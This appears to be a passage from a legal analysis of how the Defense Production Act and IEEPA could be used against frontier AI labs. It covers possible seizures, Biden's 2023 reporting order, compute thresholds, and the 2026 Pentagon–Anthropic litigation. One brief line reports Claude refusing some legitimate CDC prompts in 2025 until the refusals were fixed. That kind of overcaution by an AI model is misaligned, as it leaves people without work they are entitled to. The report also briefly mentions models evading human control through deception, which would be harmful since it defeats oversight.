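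These rulings concern shops and warehouses, not software, and interpret a law that has since expired, but a court dealing with a frontier lab would face much the same choice. On a broad reading, Congress wanted the armed forces to get what they ordered, and it should not matter whether the supplier delivers physical goods or digital files. Section 18 slightly supports this reading because it treats a facility as capable of producing goods if it is already "producing or furnishing" them.

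The narrow reading seems stronger today. Section 18 carries a felony penalty, and courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine. And Congress let a general power to requisition property lapse, so a court might hesitate to find a similar power in an older law about supply orders. A shooting war could make courts more open to the broad reading. The appeals court that read "production" so broadly ruled in June 1945, when the country was still fighting Japan.

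### What would possession give the government?

Section 18 lets the government take "immediate possession" of a facility and operate it to produce the goods it needs. The government could not properly seize a data center just to switch it off, so stopping a training run or blocking a release would require another law.

Roosevelt's (1944) *Executive Order 9438* covered Montgomery Ward's buildings, personal property and "other assets" used in the business, and it let the Secretary exercise the company's contractual rights. A president could write a similar order for an AI lab, covering its servers, cloud contracts and customer agreements. But section 18 mentions only the facility, so a court could hold that it doesn't authorize the rest of the order.

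The government could also take legal possession of a company without gaining control of it. On April 27, 1944, two soldiers carried Avery out of the Chicago headquarters. He kept running most of the company by telephone, Waxman and Weitzman recount. The Bend Bulletin (1945), an Oregon newspaper, reported that when the Army came in December, Avery and other company representatives declined to run the business under its direction. The general in charge asked the Justice Department to investigate, with help from the FBI. The Army had to impound the company's records, dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and seize further properties that the business could not run without.

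A frontier lab could resist a seizure by technical means. If it had encrypted its weights, soldiers could hold every server in a building and still be unable to use the model. Staff elsewhere might be able to lock the government out or keep serving customers from a data center in another state. The government would argue that a right to operate the facility includes a right to the passwords needed to operate it, though Section 18 doesn't say so. The government could ask a court to order company officers not to interfere, as it did with Montgomery Ward and sixteen of its officers. It could also threaten to prosecute executives who withheld passwords to keep the defense order from being filled.

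Section 18 leaves federal and state employment standards in place at a seized plant. Nothing in it requires ordinary employees to work for the government or stops a researcher from resigning. Resignations would do the most damage if the order was for a new model, because, as jhallard argues, what a few researchers know can determine whether a lab stays at the frontier.

If a seized company's managers refused to cooperate, the government could bring in someone else to run it. In August 1942 the Army seized the S. A. Woods Company of Boston, which made artillery shells, after its managers defied the War Labor Board. They would not cooperate, so the Army hired a Texas maker of cotton-processing machinery, which ran the works for the rest of the war. The obvious candidate to run a seized AI lab would be one of its competitors. The competitor's engineers could probably get the lab's chips running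 their own models within weeks. Continuing the lab's research would be much harder, because they would have to work out from its code and records what its staff had been trying to do.

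## How did the government use the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report in 2023?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to make the developers of very large AI models report on their training plans, security and safety tests. He relied on section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4555), which lets the government demand information. This power is much milder than a rated order or a seizure, but using it on AI developers still caused a dispute over what the Act is for. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

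### The power to demand information

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person, require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property." The main condition in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* is that the president must consider the demand "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

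Before requiring a company to answer, an official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The president does not have to declare an emergency or offer the company a contract. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not disclose the company's answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule commits a crime.

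A company that willfully refuses to answer faces a maximum fine of $10,000 and a year in prison, the same as for disobeying a rated order. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Section 705 sets no maximum for that punishment, so a frontier lab would have more reason to fear contempt than the fine.

Under section 705, the power to demand information lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. But section 705 is one of the parts due to expire on December 11, so a lab that received a new demand during a lapse could argue that the two-year extension had also expired.

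The government might try to use section 705 to get a copy of a lab's model weights, because the weights are literally information. The lab would answer that the section lets officials learn about an industry, not acquire its products. Officials who wanted to run the model would struggle to explain how that helped them administer the Act. The government would have a better case for inspecting the lab's premises to see how well it guards the weights.

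Most uses of section 705 are routine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, surveys industries at the request of the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies. It typically asks about employment, suppliers, finances, production and research. Agencies use the answers to compare companies and to notice when the country is losing the ability to make something.

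### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models." These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

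The companies had to report on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require a company to run tests, get approval before releasing a model, or hand over its weights.

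Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A separate part of the order used IEEPA to propose requiring reports on foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud services.

The order set temporary thresholds, measured in operations (the individual calculations a computer performs), and required Commerce to replace them and keep the new ones up to date. The table compares the temporary thresholds with those Commerce proposed in 2024.

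| What triggers a report | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

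A cluster that just met the speed threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, and about 17 minutes to pass the biological threshold. The order did not explain why the biological threshold was lower, but models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually much smaller than general ones, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed nearly all of them. The lower threshold did not apply to a general model that had learned a lot of biology, because its training data would not be primarily biological.

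### The first demands and the proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. The safety tests did not yet have a common standard, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), so the answers may have been hard to compare.

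BIS then tried to turn the survey into a permanent duty. The Commerce Department's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule published on September 11, would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so in the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions on training, weights, red-team tests and anything else about safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
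3. BIS could send back an incomplete answer, which the company would have to correct within 14 days. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter. After seven such quarters in a row it could stop.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation.

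The revocation did not change section 705. In its proposal, BIS said its authority to collect information came from Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that divides the DPA's powers among departments. Commerce could therefore send AI companies another mandatory survey without a new order from the president, as long as the Act is in force.

### Which companies reported?

At least some companies reported to the government. About a year after Biden's order, the Department of Commerce stated that developers of the most powerful systems had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. The companies' names, how many there were and what they disclosed do not appear to be public, which the confidentiality rule in section 705 would largely explain.

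Before the survey went out, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the order would cover OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. BIS's proposal estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the threshold for training was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." The January survey also covered companies that were only planning models above that threshold, so a company could have received it without having trained anything above 10^26 operations.

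### Was the reporting duty lawful?

In its proposal, BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies would produce models that the defense industry could use. BIS said the government also needed to know whether those models were reliable and secure, because a model that fails or that an enemy can manipulate is of little use in a weapon, and whether they had dangerous capabilities, because adversaries might use them and the government might have to pay for defenses. On this reading, section 705 covers nearly any information that helps officials decide whether to use another DPA power, such as funding production.

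Senator Mike Rounds objected that "there's not a national emergency" on AI, Politico reported in *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), but section 705 does not require one. At a House hearing that March, Representative Nancy Mace called the use of the Act "quite frankly illegal" and worried about giving trade secrets to a department whose email had been hacked the year before, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Representative Gerry Connolly defended Biden on the ground that Congress was doing nothing about AI. That may be a good political argument, but Congress's inaction does not expand the president's authority under the Act.

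At the same hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, raised an objection closer to the legal problem. He argued that the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

Mehra (2025) developed that argument in *Executive Orders on AI* for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. Mehra concedes that section 705 is broad but points out that it covers only information needed to enforce or administer the DPA, a law about supplying what the country needs for its defense. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, which Mehra considers too far from national defense.

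The point about bias and jobs is weak because those subjects come from other parts of the order. Section 4.2 dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of weights. Mehra is more persuasive in arguing that the reports looked more useful for writing future AI regulation than for producing anything. Administration officials gave critics some support by describing the government's aims as a product-safety regulator might. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public." The Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability."

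Mehra also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* for the rule that a president must show a clear link between an order and the purpose of the statute behind it. The case concerned an order President Clinton issued under a federal procurement law, but it offers less support than it seems to, because the appeals court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labor law. A lab could also invoke the major questions doctrine, but BIS estimated that the proposed rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even if a court added the cost of delayed releases, as Mehra would, a reporting duty on that scale is hard to compare with the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down in 2026.

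The January survey was probably easier to defend than the quarterly rule because it resembled the industry studies that Congress approved in 2003. The quarterly rule would have had no end date, required companies to report future plans, and let BIS add questions. Mehra accepts that a president could make AI companies disclose security weaknesses if the order were tied to specific foreign threats, so a future administration might be able to ask many of the same questions if it gave better reasons.

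No court ruled on these questions, because apparently no company sued or openly refused to answer. The survey cost little to complete, and the answers were confidential. Suing would also have meant opposing the bureau that decides on a company's export licenses. Members of Congress and think tanks had no duty to report, so they would have struggled to show the personal injury that federal courts require. The quarterly rule never took effect, and the revocation then left nothing to challenge.

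The legal site Lawfare argues that this precedent makes it harder for a company to claim that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But Biden used only the Act's Title VII power to collect information, which gives a court little guidance on what the government can make a lab do under Title I.

### What happens to a rule set at 10^26 operations?

Counting operations was practical for BIS because a lab knows roughly how many a training run will take and can give notice before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The weakness of this measure is that labs keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

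In March 2025 Anthropic told the programmer Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though later models would be much bigger. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, also stayed below that number. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in a post on X in early December 2026, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The models stayed below it even when the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

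If Biden's order were still in force with its original threshold, most of those models would not have triggered a report. The largest ones might have. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then do the work of three operations with one. Those figures are rough, but they show how the threshold would age:

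| Model of the same ability | Operations needed | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A copycat after a threefold gain in efficiency | 1 × 10^26 | No, because the rule applies only above 10^26 |
| A copycat after a second threefold gain | About 3 × 10^25 | No |

All three models could be equally good at finding software flaws or helping with a biological weapon. The government would learn of the ability when the richest lab first reached it, but might not learn that it had spread to others.

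The 2024 proposal would have remained somewhat more effective than the original order, which applied the threshold to each model separately. Under the proposal, a single training run above 10^26 operations would have made a company subject to reporting. BIS could then have asked about all of the company's dual-use models, however little compute it used to train them, because the definition of such a model did not mention operations.

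A company would also have had to report if it bought a large enough computing cluster. In 2023 that meant about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second. A lab that rented its chips could have argued that it had not acquired a cluster, and if it also kept every training run below 10^26 operations, it might not have had to report.

Commerce could have lowered the threshold, since the order directed it to update the thresholds. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more of the models McCandlish described, but it would also cover companies well behind the frontier, and Commerce would have to lower it again as methods improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage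 of training. A rule based on loss would track ability more closely than one based on operations, but it would miss what the model learned afterwards from reinforcement learning.

Section 705 does not require any threshold. Commerce could choose the frontier labs by name and send them a survey, much as it chose the recipients in January 2024. A lab could still challenge the survey's purpose, but it could not avoid the survey by training its models more efficiently.

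## What happened when the Pentagon considered using the Defense Production Act against AI companies in 2026?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model, Claude, without two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth did not issue an order. Instead he declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from contracts, and the two sides have been in court since March. In November, The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed the Act again, this time as leverage over the board of the chipmaker Nvidia, which the Pentagon denies.

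### The two limits on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than those for commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

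That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure it. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

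The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael objected that the company's terms would constrain the department more than the law does. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, though Anthropic maintained that the two limits had not affected any government mission.

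### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the DPA, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

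President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

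Neither post mentioned the DPA, but the ban on doing business with Anthropic could have hurt the company more than a rated order. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, are both major Pentagon contractors. If they had followed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic would have lost the compute it needs to operate.

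### Could the Act have removed the limits?

The legality of a DPA order would have depended on its contents, which Hegseth did not describe publicly. Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed the possible orders in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published the day after the ultimatum. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

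If the Pentagon had only wanted more of Claude, or wanted it sooner, it could have placed a rated order, which moves the government to the front of the queue. Rozenshtein regards that power as well established. But a supplier can insist on its regular terms of sale, and the Pentagon's terms had always included the two limits. An ordinary rated order would therefore have given the Pentagon more of the service it already had, with the same limits.

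The Pentagon wanted the same service without the limits. Its lawyers could have argued that this was not a new product, since the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. It later came out in court that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, which supports this argument. The Commerce Department could also have directed the company to accept the order despite its regular terms.

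The government could also have tried the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government. Anthropic would have replied that its limits are part of what it sells and that it offers Claude to no one without them. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk."

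The allocation argument seems weaker than Rozenshtein suggests. To allocate something is to divide it among uses, so the "conditions" could be conditions on who gets how much. Rewriting a supplier's license goes well beyond that. Commerce also reserves allocations for when rated orders are not enough, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from," which would have made it hard to claim a shortage.

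A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model would have gone further, and the government would have needed to read the Act broadly to justify it. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security already hold this broad reading. They believe the government can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. The Act's text gives this view some support, because the president may require anyone he finds "capable" of performing an order to accept it, and Anthropic is clearly capable of training a version of Claude. The definition of "services" also includes the development of a critical technology item.

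Baker disagrees with the agencies. If Congress had meant the Act to cover products that a company does not normally supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Rozenshtein, who relies on Baker for this point, adds that the major questions doctrine favors the narrower reading. He also thinks it is easier to call a retrained model a new product than a model offered under new contract terms. The way the technology works supports this distinction, because Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.

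The closest precedent for such an order is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused because the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer." Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly grants a power to compel, but that a court might still balk at making a company build something contrary to its product. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, though that question is unsettled.

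The Pentagon might not have gotten everything it wanted by winning on the contract terms alone, because training also affects which requests a model refuses. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If Claude had refused a military task in the same way, the Pentagon would have needed an unwilling company to retrain the model, and its legal case was weakest for ordering retraining. The Pentagon later told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a new version of Claude, and an order to retrain the model would have given the company an opportunity to do so.

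### What a supply-chain risk designation requires

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic. One was section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress enacted because it worried that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The section lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that run weapons, intelligence work or military command. It addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on or degrade it.

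Before excluding anyone, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement or other relevant officials;
2. determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
3. notify committees of Congress and tell them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not do.

Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The section gives the company no right to notice or a hearing beforehand.

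Endrias and Rozenshtein argued on March 2 that this law did not fit Anthropic. Terms in the law such as "sabotage" and "subvert" suggest a hidden attack by an enemy, whereas Anthropic's limits were in a contract that the Pentagon had signed. The government had publicly used its supply-chain exclusion laws only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The Pentagon could also have taken the less intrusive measure of letting the contract end and buying from a competitor. Section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

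Endrias and Rozenshtein also thought the DPA threat undermined the designation. Hegseth had suggested that the military could not do without Claude, and three days later he called its maker a danger to the military. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because an unreliable supplier does more harm to a customer who depends on it. Endrias and Rozenshtein accepted that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation poses a real problem for the military. But that does not explain why the Pentagon was willing to keep using Claude for another six months. According to The Wall Street Journal, American forces used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban.

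The second law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), which normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond. The government can skip that step for an urgent national security reason, and Hegseth did so. Companies can challenge an order under the 2018 act only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and on March 9 it filed cases in Washington and San Francisco.

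### What the courts decided

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked both social media directives and the section 3252 designation | To restore the position before February 27 while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act | Harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict |
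| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and found a permanent injunction appropriate | Retaliation for speech, lack of prior notice, and violations of section 3252 |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 | The act does not require a hostile motive, and courts should defer on national security |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Michael wrote it on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government backed away from that claim once it became clear that Anthropic cannot access a model after the Pentagon has installed it. It then argued that the company might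 tamper with a future version, but Lin saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of this more than any other supplier.

That left a lack of trust, which the memorandum tied to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She found that the DPA threat weakened the government's case because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She also cited a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that "we are very close here" in their contract talks.

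The designation also failed on procedural grounds. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and choose another supplier.

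The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 act or the Constitution. That act's definition of supply-chain risk resembles the one in section 3252, but its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert." The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something, whatever the motive. The decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems by deception, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits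 that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of this conflict, but not the disagreement about free speech, because the two courts looked at largely the same events. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the Pentagon can pressure a frontier lab without the DPA. It cannot use the 2018 act to make the lab supply anything, but it can exclude a lab that insists on limits, even if the lab is open about them and means no harm.

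On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse predicted that day that it would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government has also appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

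The designation under the 2018 act remains in force for now. MeriTalk reported in April, when the court refused to suspend the designation, that it stops defense contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, a point the Justice Department had accepted in the California case, according to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

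### The Nvidia episode

On November 23, 2026, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as president and chief executive, 11 days after he had resigned. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg and others had discussed his return and whether the threat of the DPA could serve as leverage (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). A Pentagon official told Cook that the discussions "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal. Trump said he had been in touch with Nvidia's board himself and had "convinced them" to bring Huang back. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned the Act to the board.

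The DPA does not let a president choose a company's executives, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes. But an unnamed administration official told The Washington Post that the government could use the law to make Nvidia "shift more of its production to military projects," which would reduce the company's profits. Chips are clearly "materials" under the Act, so the Pentagon would have a much stronger legal case for ordering them than for ordering Anthropic to change its terms.

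An order for military chips could look lawful even if its purpose was to influence the board. Nvidia would have to prove that purpose in court, under a statute whose only test is what the president "deems" necessary or appropriate for national defense. Lin was able to look past the government's stated reasons in Anthropic's case largely because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their anger publicly. An order would be harder to challenge if officials kept their motives private.

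A threat is even easier to make because it requires no written determination or delivery date. It also leaves the company with no order to challenge. Baker observed that merely having a power available can give the government "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein made the same point about Hegseth, arguing that he did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior.

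Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act did not change Anthropic's behavior, and he did not invoke the Act when the company refused to comply. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, so their agreement is not evidence that the threat worked on them. If the Post's account of the Nvidia discussions is right, officials still thought nine months later that the Act might be useful as leverage, even for a purpose it does not cover.

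Hegseth may have had good reason not to issue the order. Anthropic could have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend it within days. A ruling that the DPA cannot change a lab's terms would have made the same threat less credible against every other lab. Without a ruling, companies cannot be sure whether the government has that power.

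## What can the International Emergency Economic Powers Act reach inside an American AI company?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president control an AI company's dealings with foreign investors, customers and suppliers. Presidents mostly use it to freeze property and forbid transactions. It does not clearly let the president stop an American lab from training a model in the United States or releasing it to Americans. It would also have been little use for what Hegseth wanted from Anthropic, because it does not let the government place an order with a supplier.

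### The threat has to come from abroad

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress passed to control dealings with the enemy in the First World War. In the 1930s Congress extended that law to peacetime emergencies and domestic transactions (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). In 1977 it limited the 1917 law to wartime and passed IEEPA, which gave the president narrower powers in other emergencies. A Senate committee's report on the bill stated that authority to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions would not be granted." An AI lab challenging an order about its domestic business would rely heavily on that statement.

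Section 1701 requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." The president may use the Act only to deal with the threat he has declared, so a new threat requires a new declaration.

A foreign intelligence service trying to steal model weights would meet this test, and so would foreign hackers using an American model to attack the power grid. The Act would be harder to use against a model that its developers cannot control, because that danger starts inside the United States. The government might argue that foreign competition pushes labs to take such risks, but that is a rather remote foreign source.

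Even so, a lab would probably have a better chance challenging what an order does than disputing the emergency behind it. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that question.

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before acting under IEEPA. He must then report why the threat qualifies, what he is doing about it and which countries are involved, and update the report every six months. Even so, Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies declared under IEEPA by January 2024, 39 of them still in effect. A president might not need to declare a new emergency to act on AI, because earlier declarations cover foreign cyberattacks and technology from foreign adversaries.

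### Nine verbs and a foreign interest

Section 1702, titled *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code, contains the president's main powers. He may investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a dealing in property, or block it while an investigation continues. Dealings include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting. But these powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest."

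Most frontier labs have many such connections. The table shows how the rule might apply to some of them, assuming the president has declared an emergency that fits.

| What the lab does | Possible foreign interest | What the president could try to order |
|---|---|---|
| Sells model access to a customer abroad | The customer's contract | An end to the service, or conditions on it |
| Rents a data center in another country | The landlord's property and lease | A ban on payments, or on running models there |
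| Buys chips from a foreign manufacturer | The seller's interest in the goods | A ban on importing them |
| Gives shares to employees who are foreign nationals | The employees' shares | A freeze on those shares |
| Posts weights for anyone to download | The foreign user's copy | Limits on foreign downloads, unless the exception for information applies |
| Trains a model in the United States with its own money and chips | None that is obvious | Probably nothing |

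The president may have the most leverage over training through chip imports. He could use IEEPA to ban imports of AI chips, the most advanced of which come largely from Taiwan, though he would have to explain how keeping chips out of an American data center dealt with a foreign threat. He could not easily use it to stop a training run on chips that a lab already owns outright.

The government reads "any interest" broadly, and courts have often agreed. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an Illinois charity argued that the Treasury could not freeze its assets because they belonged to an American corporation. A federal appeals court rejected the argument, holding that a foreigner who benefits from property can have an interest in it without legally owning it. American incorporation therefore does not fully protect an AI lab.

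The Constitution gives a lab more protection. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury*, decided ten years later, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Oregon charity. Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal trial courts in California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters.

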